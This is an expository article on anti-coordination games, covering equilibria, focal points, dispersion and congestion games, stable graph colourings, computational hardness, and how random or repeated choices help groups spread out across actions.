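# Anti-coordination in games with many players: how groups end up taking different actions

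## Games in which players need to differ

In an anti-coordination game, players do better when their actions differ than when they match. Alpern and Reyniers (2002), in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, give an example. Some friends in New York are expecting a visit from an old friend who moved away. They do not know where the visitor will arrive, so they want someone at each likely place. If they all go to the same railway station, the visitor may land at an airport and find nobody there. Any arrangement with one friend at each place would work, but there are many such arrangements, and if the friends cannot talk beforehand, none of them has a reason to pick one place over another.

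Male animals face a similar problem when they look for territories where there are no other males. *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (Kun, Powers and Reyzin, 2013) also mentions miners deciding where to drill, employees who want to learn skills their colleagues don't have, and aircraft, which can crash if they choose the same flight path.

### Two friends and two places

Describing such a situation as a game means specifying the *players*, the *actions* each can choose, and the *payoff* each receives. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for a player, given everyone's choices. Suppose only two friends, Ana and Ben, can each go to the station or the airport. They choose at the same moment and cannot talk. Each gets 1 if they go to different places, because together they cover both, and 0 if they go to the same place. In the table, Ana's payoff comes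 first.

| | Ben: station | Ben: airport |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: station | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ana: airport | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *pure strategy* is a definite choice of action, such as going to the station. A player with a *mixed strategy* chooses at random with fixed probabilities, for instance by tossing a coin. When players randomise, they compare strategies by expected payoff, the average they would get over many plays.

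A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing alone. It is *strict* if any player who changes alone does worse, and *weak* if some player could change alone and do equally well. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that a game can have several equilibria, in which case the theory alone does not predict which will occur.

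When Ana is at the station and Ben is at the airport, each gets 1, and either would get 0 by moving to join the other. This is a strict Nash equilibrium, as is the reverse, with Ana at the airport and Ben at the station. It is not an equilibrium for both to be at the station, since either would gain by leaving.

There is one more equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose Ben goes to the station with probability *q*. Ana's expected payoff is then 1 − *q* if she goes to the station, since she succeeds when Ben is at the airport, and *q* if she goes to the airport. She should go to the station if *q* is below 1/2 and to the airport if *q* is above 1/2, so she is willing to randomise only if *q* is exactly 1/2. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so if both randomise in equilibrium, each goes to the station with probability 1/2. There is no equilibrium in which only one of them randomises,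 because if one player's choice is certain, the other does better by going to the other place. The game therefore has three equilibria. In the mixed one, Ana and Ben end up apart half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1/2, which is half of what either pure equilibrium would give them. The mixed equilibrium is also weak, because while Ben randomises half and half, Ana gets 1/2 whatever she does.

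The payoffs need not be 1 and 0. In *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (2020), the general condition for two players is that each gets more from either outcome in which their actions differ than from either outcome in which they match. Ana may prefer the airport to the station, as long as she would rather have the station to herself than share the airport. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) uses a weaker condition, that each player's best response to any action is the other action. This includes the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves would have preferred it if both had swerved. The stricter condition suits a group with a joint task, whose members never want to match.

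Sometimes the gain from differing is modest. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two firms recruit from one pool of applicants, half of them highly productive. Each firm has an AI agent screen the applicants, and the agent can concentrate on either CVs or letters. The two sources are equally informative, but if both agents concentrate on the same one, both firms make the same mistakes. Highly productive people make up 69% of each firm's recruits when the agents use the same source and 73% when they use different ones.

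### Why matching is easier

In a matching game, which economists usually call a coordination game, the 0s and 1s in the table change places, so Ana and Ben each get 1 if they go to the same place. This game also has two strict pure equilibria and a half-and-half mixed equilibrium that gives each player 1/2. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* notes that renaming one player's strategies turns an anti-coordination game into a coordination game. If Ben's station is called "airport" and his airport "station", while Ana's names stay the same, the two go to different places when they choose the same word. With two players and two actions, the payoffs therefore give no reason to expect one game to be harder than the other, so whatever makes matching easier for real people must come from the names.

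Choosing the same action as others is easier than choosing a different one. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place. Many were students at Yale, and a large share answered that they would wait at the information desk in Grand Central Station. In the interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), he explained to Aaron Steelman that most students in New England went to single-sex colleges, couples met in New York, and the trains all ran to Grand Central. Schelling had thought of the question while driving across the country with two college friends, after they lost one another in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon thinking, without discussing it, about where each would go if it happened again. That evening they found that all three had chosen the main post office, where they usually collected letters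 from home.

An option like this, which stands out to everyone for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, is called a *focal point*. Focal points can make coordination much easier. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match, just 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet Aharon and colleagues note that people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. Formally, they give each equilibrium a salience score, which measures how much it stands out, and call the equilibrium with the highest score focal. The score depends on who is playing and when. For example, Schelling told Steelman that later students almost never answered Grand Central.

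Suppose the station is the more striking of Ana and Ben's two places. In the matching game, each expects the other to notice this and goes there. In the game where they need to differ, Ana might expect Ben to go to the station and so go to the airport herself. But Ben can reason about her in the same way, and then both end up at the airport. If both think one step further, both go to the station. They end up in the same place whenever they reason the same number of steps.

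The salience score doesn't help the friends choose between the two pure equilibria either. The equilibria differ only in which friend goes to the station and which to the airport, so anything that makes a place stand out adds the same amount to both. With five places to choose from, a focal point could pick out the two worth covering, but not who goes to which. For that the players need a label, a feature that distinguishes them from each other, such as age or order of arrival.

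Two players who follow the same strategy can match every time, but if they choose independently between two places, they can differ at most half the time. Suppose each goes to one place with probability *p* and to the other with probability 1 − *p*. They match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. They end up apart with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/2. Ballestero and colleagues prove an extreme version for players who are computer programs. If both run the same deterministic program on the same input, they get the highest possible payoff in a matching game and the lowest possible payoff in a game of differing.

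*Heuristic Centered-Belief Players* (Wolff, 2023) finds that team reasoning does not help when players need to differ. In team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", which on some accounts of focal points explains well why both players go to the place that stands out. When two players need to differ, the team's best plan is to send one each way, but nothing distinguishes the players, so neither can tell which way to go. The best plan that both can follow is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, which is the same one they would play without team reasoning.

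In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (2014), Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden showed pairs of students rows of boxes in which one box was the odd one out. One set of four held the words "love", "hate", "detest" and "dislike". With four boxes, students chose the odd one 76% of the time when they earned money for choosing the same box, and 23% of the time when they earned it for choosing different boxes. Random choice would give 25%. With eight boxes, the figures were 76% and 15%, against 12.5% for random choice. Students tended to choose the odd box when they needed to match, but had no shared tendency to choose or avoid it when they needed to differ. This does not prove that each student chose at random, since some may have avoided the odd box while others chose it because they expected everyone else to avoid it.

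People do not always spread out evenly, even when they would gain by it. A player in a lottery with a shared jackpot should want numbers that few others have picked. But 205 people had to split the German lottery jackpot on 18 June 1977 because they had all bet on the numbers that won the Dutch lottery a week earlier. *The Lottery Player's Fallacy* (Wolff, 2021) argues that something similar happens in games. Once people conclude that no option is better than another, they stop thinking about the other players and bet on one. The evidence is strong for hide-and-seek, in which one player wants to match and the other does not, but weaker for games where both want to differ. In those games, the most popular choice was also the most popular bet in half of the sets of options, compared with the quarter expected by chance, and the overall correlation was low enough to be due to chance.

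Players can differ more easily when there are more actions than they need. With two players and *n* actions, a matching game has *n* pure equilibria and a game of differing has *n*(*n* − 1), so five places give 5 and 20. With more than two places, the equilibria of the differing game are weak, because a player can move to an empty place and do equally well. Two players who choose at random among five places differ four times in five. When Ballestero and colleagues asked people to name any city, any colour and so on, pairs gave the same answer 14% of the time with nothing at stake, 31% when matching was rewarded and 4% when differing was rewarded. Pairs made up of two copies of the same language model matched far more often under all three conditions. Averaged across the sixteen models, they gave the same answer 27% of the time even when differing was rewarded. Differing is hard when there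 are barely enough actions for everyone, or when the players are too much alike.

### When coordination fails

The term *coordination failure* has two meanings. It can mean a collision that happens because the players aimed at different equilibria. If Ana expects the equilibrium in which she takes the station, and Ben expects the one in which he does, both go to the station and both get 0. It can also mean an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another equilibrium of the same game. In the coin-tossing equilibrium, for example, neither player can do better alone, but each has an expected payoff of 1/2, compared with 1 in either pure equilibrium.

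Players can lose more by failing to choose different actions than by accepting the less valuable one. In Wolff's 2023 study, two people each choose an amount of 27, 30 or 33 and receive it only if the other chooses a different amount. He compares them to two firms choosing among three markets of unequal value, where firms that enter the same market compete their profits away. If one player takes 33 and the other 30, neither wants to switch. If they have no way to decide who takes which, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to choose 27, 30 and 33 with probabilities of 26%, 34% and 40%. Each then expects just under 20, about a third less than the player who takes 30 would get if the other took 33. Wolff's 168 participants chose the three amounts 31%, 21% and 48% of the time. Two of them drawn at random would have chosen the same amount in about 37% of cases, slightly more often than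 in the symmetric equilibrium.

Adding a third friend and a third place allows outcomes between success and failure. Two friends may choose the same place while the third is alone, and the payoff rule must specify whether that is worth anything. Success by chance is also less likely, since three people who each pick one of three places at random cover all three with probability 2/9.

Groups can deal with this by having members choose at random and accepting some collisions. If some label tells the members apart, they can take on different roles in the joint task, though unequal roles can cause resentment. Cigler and Faltings's *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* considers two players who compete for a resource that only one can use. In that game, the pure equilibria are efficient but unfair, and the mixed equilibrium is fair but wasteful. In other groups, members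 already care about different things, and each pursues their own. A group can also prioritise, concentrating on some goals and leaving others unachieved. The friends in New York, for example, might cover the station and the main airport and leave the bus terminal to chance.

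## The all-different game and its pure equilibria

Suppose Clara joins Ana and Ben, and there are three places to cover: the station, the airport and the bus terminal. Partial success is now possible, and there are several reasonable ways to score it.

In an all-different game, *n* players choose at the same moment from *n* actions, and the aim is for everyone to choose a different one. A *profile* is a list of everyone's choices. Each player has *n* options, so there are *n*ⁿ profiles. All the actions differ in *n*! of them (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), because the first player can take any action, the next any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on. The three friends have 27 profiles, of which 6 are all-different.

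Under the *team rule*, each player gets 1 if all the actions differ and 0 otherwise. This suits a task that is worthless unless every part gets done. Under the *individual rule*, a player gets 1 for being alone on an action and 0 for sharing it, whatever happens elsewhere. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) describes such a case, in which searchers each commit to a site without knowing where the others will go, and a searcher who finds a resource alone earns social status in proportion to the resource's value. Under the *crowding rule*, a player loses 1 for each other player on the same action. Alpern and Reyniers use this rule for a selfish version of their problem, in which each player's loss equals the number of neighbours at the same location.

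With two players, all three rules describe the same game, since each player gains 1 by being apart. With three players they differ.

| Outcome | Profiles | Team rule | Individual rule | Crowding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three apart | 6 | 1 each | 1 each | 0 each |
| Two together, one alone | 18 | 0 each | 0 for the pair, 1 for the third | −1 for the pair, 0 for the third |
| All three together | 3 | 0 each | 0 each | −2 each |

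### A collision leaves an action empty

Under the individual rule, the *n*! all-different profiles are the only pure equilibria. In each of them every action is taken, so a player who moves alone must join someone else and their payoff drops from 1 to 0. This makes the equilibria strict. If two players share an action, the *n* players occupy at most *n* − 1 actions, so at least one action is empty. Either of the two can move there and raise their payoff from 0 to 1, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

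The same proof works for the crowding rule. A player who moves from a shared action to an empty one raises their payoff to 0, and a player who deviates from an all-different profile lowers theirs from 0 to −1.

The proof assumes that every player can take the empty action. Alpern and Reyniers also consider players who can each use only certain locations. By Hall's marriage theorem, an all-different assignment then exists exactly when, for every *k*, any *k* players can use at least *k* locations between them. Even when one exists, the group can get stuck in an equilibrium where some players share a location. Suppose Ana and Ben can reach only the station and the airport, and Clara can reach only the airport and the bus terminal. If Ana and Ben are both at the station and Clara is at the airport, nobody gains by moving alone. Ana or Ben would still be sharing after moving to the airport, and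 Clara is already alone. But if Clara moved to the terminal and Ana to the airport, all three would have separate locations.

Restrictions also reduce the number of solutions. In one of Alpern and Reyniers' examples, the players and locations form a circle and each player can use the two neighbouring locations. However many players there are, only two all-different assignments remain: everyone takes the location on their left, or everyone takes the one on their right.

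### Equilibria of failure under the team rule

Under the team rule, the all-different profiles are again strict equilibria, since a lone change takes everyone's payoff from 1 to 0. There are also weak equilibria in which the group fails. When the group fails, everyone gets 0, and a player gains by moving only if that one move makes all the actions different. This is possible when the group uses exactly *n* − 1 actions, because then two players share an action, one action is empty, and either of the two can move to it. If the group uses *n* − 2 actions or fewer, one move can add at most one action, so the group still fails. Each of these profiles is a weak equilibrium, since no player gains or loses by moving alone.

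To count these equilibria, subtract the other profiles from the total. There are *n*! all-different profiles. In a profile that uses exactly *n* − 1 actions, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to choose the pair. If the pair counts as a single player, there are *n* − 1 players to place on different actions out of *n*, which they can do in *n*! ways. The number of failure equilibria is therefore

*n*ⁿ − *n*! − *n*! × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

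| Players | Profiles | All-different | One move short | Failure equilibria | Share of profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 256 | 24 | 144 | 88 | 34% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 | 1,200 | 1,805 | 58% |
| 6 | 46,656 | 720 | 10,800 | 35,136 | 75% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 | 163,296,000 | 9,833,075,200 | 98% |

With three friends, the failure equilibria are the three profiles in which all of them go to the same place, but with ten players, nearly every profile is a failure equilibrium.

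These equilibria depend on players being certain of what the others will do. Suppose all three friends intend to go to the station, but each has a 1% chance of going to the airport by mistake and a 1% chance of going to the terminal. If Ana goes to the station as planned, the group succeeds only if one of the others goes to the airport and the other to the terminal, which has a probability of 0.02%. If she goes to the airport instead, the group succeeds if one of the others goes to the station as planned and the other goes to the terminal by mistake, which has a probability of about 2%, so she should switch.

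The same holds for a group of any size. If Ana stays on an action she shares with Ben, the group can succeed only if he slips to some other action. If Ben is more likely to stay than to slip, then for each way the group could succeed after he slips, there is a likelier one in which he stays and Ana takes that other action. So at least one such move gives Ana a better chance than staying. The incentive can be very small, though, because the group may still need other players to slip in the right way after she moves.

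### Unequal numbers of players and actions

In 2002 the computer scientists Trond Grenager, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham defined *dispersion games*, which allow any number of players *n* and actions *k*. When there are more players than actions, some players must share an action, so Grenager and colleagues replace the all-different profile with a *maximal dispersion outcome*, in which no player can move to an action with fewer other players on it. The numbers of players on any two actions then differ by at most one.

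When *n* players choose among *k* ≥ *n* actions, every player is alone in a maximally dispersed profile, and there are *k*!/(*k* − *n*)! such profiles. If three friends each choose one of five places, they all go to different places in 60 of the 125 possible profiles. With five players and three actions, a maximally dispersed profile has two players on each of two actions and one on the third. There are three choices for the action with one player and then 30 ways to assign the players, so there are 90 such profiles out of 243.

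Under the crowding rule, the pure equilibria are exactly the maximal dispersion outcomes for any number of players and actions, because the condition for both is that nobody can move to an action with fewer others on it. Under the individual rule, when there are more players than actions, every profile that leaves no action empty is an equilibrium, because a player who shares an action gets 0 and would also get 0 by joining somebody else. With four players and two actions, for example, a three-one split and an even split are both equilibria. The three-one split is better for the players, since one of them is alone and gets 1, while everyone gets 0 in the even split.

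The team rule stated above is no use when there are more players than actions, because everyone always gets 0. Grenager and colleagues give two definitions for groups whose members all want the same outcome. In a *weak* dispersion game, every outcome the players like best is maximally dispersed, but they may rank the rest in any way. In a *strong* dispersion game, they also prefer the more dispersed of two outcomes. One outcome is more dispersed than another if the group can reach it from the other by moving one player at a time, each time to an action with fewer other players. For example, four players can go from 4-0-0-0 (all on one action) to 3-1-0-0, then to 2-1-1-0 and 1-1-1-1. Some outcomes can't be compared, such as 4-1-1 and 3-3-0 with six players and three actions, because no such move can empty an action or raise the largest number of players on any action.

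The team rule gives a weak dispersion game but not a strong one, since three friends get 0 at both 2-1-0 and 3-0-0. In another example from Grenager and colleagues, Alice, Bob and Charlie are founding a company and choosing among the jobs of chief executive, chief operating officer and chief financial officer. Bob would be a terrible chief executive, so they would rather have him share that job with one of the others and leave another job empty than fill all three with Bob as the only chief executive. This game is also weak but not strong, because their favourite outcomes are still fully dispersed.

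A strong dispersion game has no failure equilibria. In any outcome short of maximal dispersion, some player can move to a less crowded action, and everybody prefers the result. A team plays such a game if, for example, everyone loses 1 for each pair of players who collide. Groups get stuck under the team rule because it doesn't reward partial progress.

### Congestion games and the potential argument

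Under the crowding rule, the game is a *congestion game*, one of a large class that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In a congestion game, each player chooses a combination of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. Each resource has a cost that depends only on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources chosen. Under the crowding rule, each action is a resource, each player chooses one, and its cost to each user is the number of other users. The individual rule also gives a congestion game if an action costs nothing to a lone user and 1 to each player who shares it.

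Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium. His argument, set out in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024), assigns a single number, the *potential*, to each state of the game. If ℓ(*j*) is the cost of a resource when *j* players use it, then each resource with *m* users adds ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(*m*) to the potential, as if the users had arrived one by one and each had incurred the cost at the moment of arrival.

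Suppose a player moves from an action with *m* users to one with *p* users. The sum for the old action loses its last term, ℓ(*m*), which was the player's cost before the move. The sum for the new action gains the term ℓ(*p* + 1), which is the player's cost after the move. All other terms stay the same, so the potential changes by exactly as much as the player's cost. If the player changes a whole route, the same happens for each road dropped or added.

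So whenever a player moves to reduce their own cost, the potential falls by the same amount. A series of such moves can therefore never return to an earlier profile, and it must end because there are finitely many profiles. It ends only when no player can reduce their cost by moving alone, which is a pure equilibrium.

When four players share one action and three other actions are empty, the potential under the crowding rule is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, the number of colliding pairs. If one player moves to an empty action, their cost falls from 3 to 0 and the potential falls to 3. If a second player does the same, their cost falls from 2 to 0 and the potential falls to 1. A third such move brings the potential to 0, with each player on a different action.

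This argument depends on the players moving one at a time. If all four left the crowded action at once for the same empty one, the potential would still be 6. The argument also requires everyone who chooses the same action to get the same payoff, so games in which players have personal tastes need a different proof.

The team rule also has a potential, the payoff that everyone shares, so any series of improving moves must end. It can still end in failure. If play starts at a failure equilibrium, it stays there, because no single move raises the shared payoff.

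Bilò and colleagues show that every pure equilibrium has the same potential when each player chooses one action and all players face the same costs, which never fall as users are added. Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad (2011), in *A formula for Nash equilibria in monotone singleton congestion games*, give a way to list all of these equilibria. Their method ranks every combination of an action and a number of users from best to worst for a player, and takes the *n* best. Each action then gets as many players as the largest number of users listed with it.

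In one of their examples, five players choose among actions *a*, *b* and *c*. The five best combinations, in order, are being alone on *b*, alone on *c*, one of two on *c*, alone on *a* and one of three on *c*. So one player takes *a*, one takes *b* and three take *c*. Nobody wants to leave *c*, because the best they could get by moving is to be one of two on *a*, which ranks just below being one of three on *c*.

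The formula also shows when players spread out fully over actions of unequal value. With *n* players and *n* actions, the all-different profiles are the only pure equilibria if being alone on the worst action is better than sharing any action with one other player. If sharing some action with one other player is better than being alone on the worst, some players will share and leave the worst action empty.

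### Differing only from neighbours

Players often need to differ from some of the others but not from all of them. Two radio transmitters, for example, interfere only if they are close together. Kun and colleagues represent this with a graph, in which each player is a point and a line joins any two who need to differ, called neighbours. Each player picks one of *k* actions, called colours, and gets 1 for each neighbour with a different colour. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else and there are *n* colours, this is the crowding rule with a constant added to each player's payoff.

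A colouring is *stable* if no player can gain by changing colour alone, which makes it a pure equilibrium of the game. It is *strictly stable*, or a strict pure equilibrium, if every player would lose by changing colour alone. A stable colouring always exists, by a version of the potential argument. Whenever a player gains by changing colour, the number of lines whose two ends have different colours rises by at least one. So if players make such changes one at a time, they reach a stable colouring after at most as many moves as there are lines.

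A stable colouring may still have a lower total payoff than the best one. If four players in a ring have two colours and the colours alternate, every player differs from both neighbours. If two adjacent players are red and the other two are blue, each player differs from only one neighbour. This colouring is also stable, because a player who changed colour would still differ from only one neighbour, but its total payoff is half that of the alternating colouring. Kun and colleagues show that with two colours, the total in a stable colouring is never less than half the best total. With *k* colours, some colour appears on at most 1/*k* of a player's neighbours, so in any stable colouring each player differs from at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of them. The best total payoff is therefore at most *k*/(*k* − 1) times the total in the worst stable colouring, and some graphs reach this limit.

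Two colours cannot alternate all the way around a ring with an odd number of players. In a ring of five, the colours run red, blue, red, blue, red, and the last player matches the first. The stable colourings of this ring are those with exactly one matching pair of neighbours. Each player in the pair would do equally well after changing colour, since they would then clash with their other neighbour instead, so no stable colouring is strict. The pair can be in any of five places and either colour, which gives ten stable colourings out of 32.

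Odd rings also limit when renaming actions can turn a game like Ana and Ben's into a matching game. Renaming works in a network if the players fall into two groups with lines only between the groups, because one group can then swap the names of its two actions. A network can be split this way exactly when it contains no odd ring. In a network with an odd ring, differing is a separate problem from matching.

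Sometimes the wish to differ is one-sided. Suppose Ana wants to differ from Ben, Ben from Clara, and Clara from Ana, and there are only two actions. Anyone who matches the person they want to avoid can gain by switching, so in a pure equilibrium all three would have to differ from that person. This is impossible in a ring with an odd number of people, so the game has no pure equilibrium, as Kun and colleagues point out. The potential argument fails because Ana's switch may make her match Clara, and Clara's loss doesn't affect Ana's payoff.

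### When finding an equilibrium is hard

An equilibrium may exist even if nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Computer scientists call a problem *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

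Improving moves quickly lead to some stable colouring, but Kun and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a graph has a strictly stable one, for any fixed number of colours from two upwards. Deciding whether any stable colouring exists is NP-hard when a player may want to differ from a neighbour who doesn't care about differing from them. Some special cases are easier. For two-action games in which players respond to how many of their neighbours choose each action, *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows how to find an equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the network, provided the network has no rings of even length.

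The outcome with the highest total payoff is harder to find when players need to differ than when they need to match. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of game on networks with two actions, where neighbours may disagree about which action is better. In matching games, this outcome can be found quickly by splitting a network in two while cutting as little as possible. In games of differing, the goal is to cut as much as possible, which is NP-hard. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard in both.

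In congestion games, too, a pure equilibrium always exists but can be hard to find. If each player uses a single resource, a series of improving moves is always reasonably short. When players choose routes through a road network, the series can be extremely long, and no fast method of finding a pure equilibrium is known. Allowing players to randomise doesn't seem to help much. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) show that finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is at least as hard as any problem in the class continuous local search, even if the delay on each road is proportional to the traffic. They regard this as strong evidence that there is no fast method.

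In an all-different profile under any of the three rules, no group can gain by changing actions together, because everyone already has the highest payoff possible. In networks, a group can sometimes gain this way even from a colouring with the highest total payoff. Gogoi (2026), in *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, constructs a network of 91 players with three colours, in which 16 players can change colour together and each gain 1. Their neighbours lose 16 in total, so the new colouring is just as good overall. This disproved a conjecture that the best colourings are always safe from such moves. Earlier work had shown that they are safe from moves by groups of seven or fewer.

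### Who takes which action

None of these computational obstacles affects the basic all-different game, where an equilibrium is easy to write down. The game is difficult because it has so many equilibria. Ten players with ten actions can all match in ten ways, but they can all differ in 3,628,800 ways.

The payoffs don't favour any of these equilibria over the others either. In any all-different equilibrium, Ana and Ben can swap actions and the result is another equilibrium in which everyone gets the same as before. The formula of Sbabou and colleagues has the same limitation. It gives a single equilibrium in their five-player example only because it counts how many players take each action, so it treats as one the 20 ways to decide which three players take *c* and which of the other two takes *a*. A group could follow the theory perfectly and still collide, because the theory specifies how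 many players should take each action but not which players. If ten players each pick one of the 3,628,800 equilibria at random and play their own part in it, they all end up on different actions about once in 2,756 attempts.

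## Choosing at random: how often it works

A player who picks one of the all-different equilibria at random and plays their own part in it is in effect picking an action at random. Everyone choosing this way is also an equilibrium. If Ben and Clara each choose among the three places with equal probability, Ana can expect the same payoff wherever she goes, so she loses nothing by choosing at random too. The same argument holds for any number of players and under the team, individual and crowding rules.

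The equilibrium in which everyone chooses at random is weak, like the coin-tossing equilibrium for two players. Under the individual and crowding rules, it is the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. If all the friends leaned towards the station, each would do better going somewhere else. The team rule also allows failure equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, with all the players limiting themselves to the same *n* − 2 actions or fewer.

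Choosing each action with equal probability gives players who all follow the same strategy their best chance of taking different actions in a single attempt. Suppose each of the *n* players chooses the first of *n* actions with probability *p*₁, the second with probability *p*₂, and so on. The chance that all their actions differ is *n*! × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the product is largest when they all equal 1/*n*, which makes the chance *n*!/*n*ⁿ.

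| Players and actions | Chance that all differ | Chance that a given player is alone | Average share of actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 44.4% | 70.4% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 42.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 41.0% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 38.7% | 65.1% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 37.0% | 63.4% |

Each extra player cuts the group's chance of complete success by more than half, but a single player's chance falls much less. Ana is alone if the other *n* − 1 players all go elsewhere, which has probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹. This falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37%, where *e* ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. An action stays empty with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which rises towards the same 37%, so the share of actions taken falls towards 63%. When 100 players choose among 100 places, about 37 players are alone, about 37 places are empty, and the other 63 or so players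 share the remaining 26 or so places.

Whether 37% or 63% applies depends on what happens when players choose the same option. *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* (Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti, 2023) studies a game based on the cheap restaurants where Kolkata's day labourers once ate on a short lunch break. There are as many restaurants as diners, and each restaurant serves one meal a day. If several diners choose the same restaurant, one eats and the rest go hungry, so random choice feeds about 63% of a large group. Radio transmitters do worse, because two that use the same channel at once both fail. Cigler and Faltings give 37% as the most that random access to a channel can achieve.

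### Spare actions

A group is much more likely to separate if it has more actions than players. Suppose *N* players choose at random among *K* actions. Imagine them choosing one after another. The first cannot collide with anyone, the second avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on. The chance that all of them differ is

(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

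Five players choosing uniformly at random all pick different actions 3.8% of the time when there are 5 actions, 30% of the time when there are 10 and 81% of the time when there are 50. The same calculation applies to the birthday problem, in which there are 365 possible birthdays and a group of 23 people is slightly more likely than not to include two who share one.

For an even chance that players choosing at random all pick different actions, 5 players need 17 actions, 10 players need 69 and 20 players need 281. Doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of actions needed, because the number of pairs who could pick the same action grows with the square of the number of players.

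Having more actions than people helps only when the group can leave some actions unused. Employees who each want a skill that their colleagues lack can choose from hundreds of skills. The friends awaiting a visitor need someone at every place the visitor might arrive, so they benefit from extra people rather than extra places. If each friend picks one of three places at random, three friends cover all the places 22% of the time, five friends 62% and ten friends 95%. With more than three friends, some have to share a place.

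### Trying again

Players can also separate by trying more than once, provided they can see how the last attempt went. In Alpern and Reyniers' model, *n* players start at random among *n* locations. At the end of each period, everyone sees how many players are at each location, then they all move or stay at the same time. They cannot communicate, have no names for the locations, and all follow the same rule. They aim to minimize the expected delay before they separate. The delay is 0 if the first random placement separates them.

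If everyone chooses afresh each period, the expected delay is *n*ⁿ/*n*! − 1 periods, or 2,754.7 for ten players. The ten-player delay drops to 3.8 periods if players who are alone stay where they are and only the others choose again. The others choose with equal probability among all locations that do not have exactly one player, including empty ones and their current one.

| Players | Delay if everyone redraws | Delay if players who are alone stay |
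|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 63.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 162.4 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 415.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 1,066.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2,754.7 | 3.8 |

With two players the rules are identical, because one player is alone only when the other is too. Ana and Ben start apart half the time. If they start together, each stays with probability 1/2, so they separate with probability 1/2 in each period and need two periods on average. The expected delay is therefore 1/2 × 2 = 1 period. No other probability of staying works better, because two players who follow the same strategy cannot have more than a 1/2 chance of separating in any period.

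With three players, the group starts fully separated with probability 2/9, with two together and one alone with probability 6/9, and all together with probability 1/9. When two are together, the third stays put, and the pair draws between its own location and the empty one. This is the two-player problem again, and it takes two periods on average. When all three are together, they spend one period drawing among all three locations. With probability 6/9 this leaves a pair, who need two more periods, and with probability 1/9 everyone is back where they started. If *E* is the expected delay from there,

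*E* = 1 + (6/9) × 2 + (1/9) × *E*,

which gives *E* = 21/8. The overall delay is (6/9) × 2 + (1/9) × 21/8 = 13/8, or about 1.6 periods.

Larger groups shrink in the same way. Each player who settles removes one player and one location, so *r* unsettled players always have *r* locations to choose from. On average, more than 37% of them end up alone in the next period, and the rest start again as a smaller group. Cigler and Faltings quote a theorem that if the expected number left always falls by at least a fixed fraction, the expected time grows no faster than the logarithm of the starting number. By this theorem, a million players need fewer than 34 periods on average.

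No player has a reason to break the rule when the others follow it. Suppose first that everyone wants the group to separate quickly and nobody may join a player who is alone. If Ana is one of *r* unsettled players, the other *r* − 1 are drawing at random among the *r* locations, so the pattern of crowds is equally likely to turn out well whichever location she picks. Alpern and Reyniers also consider players who care only about their own crowding and may join a player who is alone. If Ana draws again, she can expect (*r* − 1)/*r* neighbours, which is less than 1. If she joins a player who was alone, she has one neighbour for certain and no better prospects later, so the rule is still an equilibrium.

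### When crowds become landmarks

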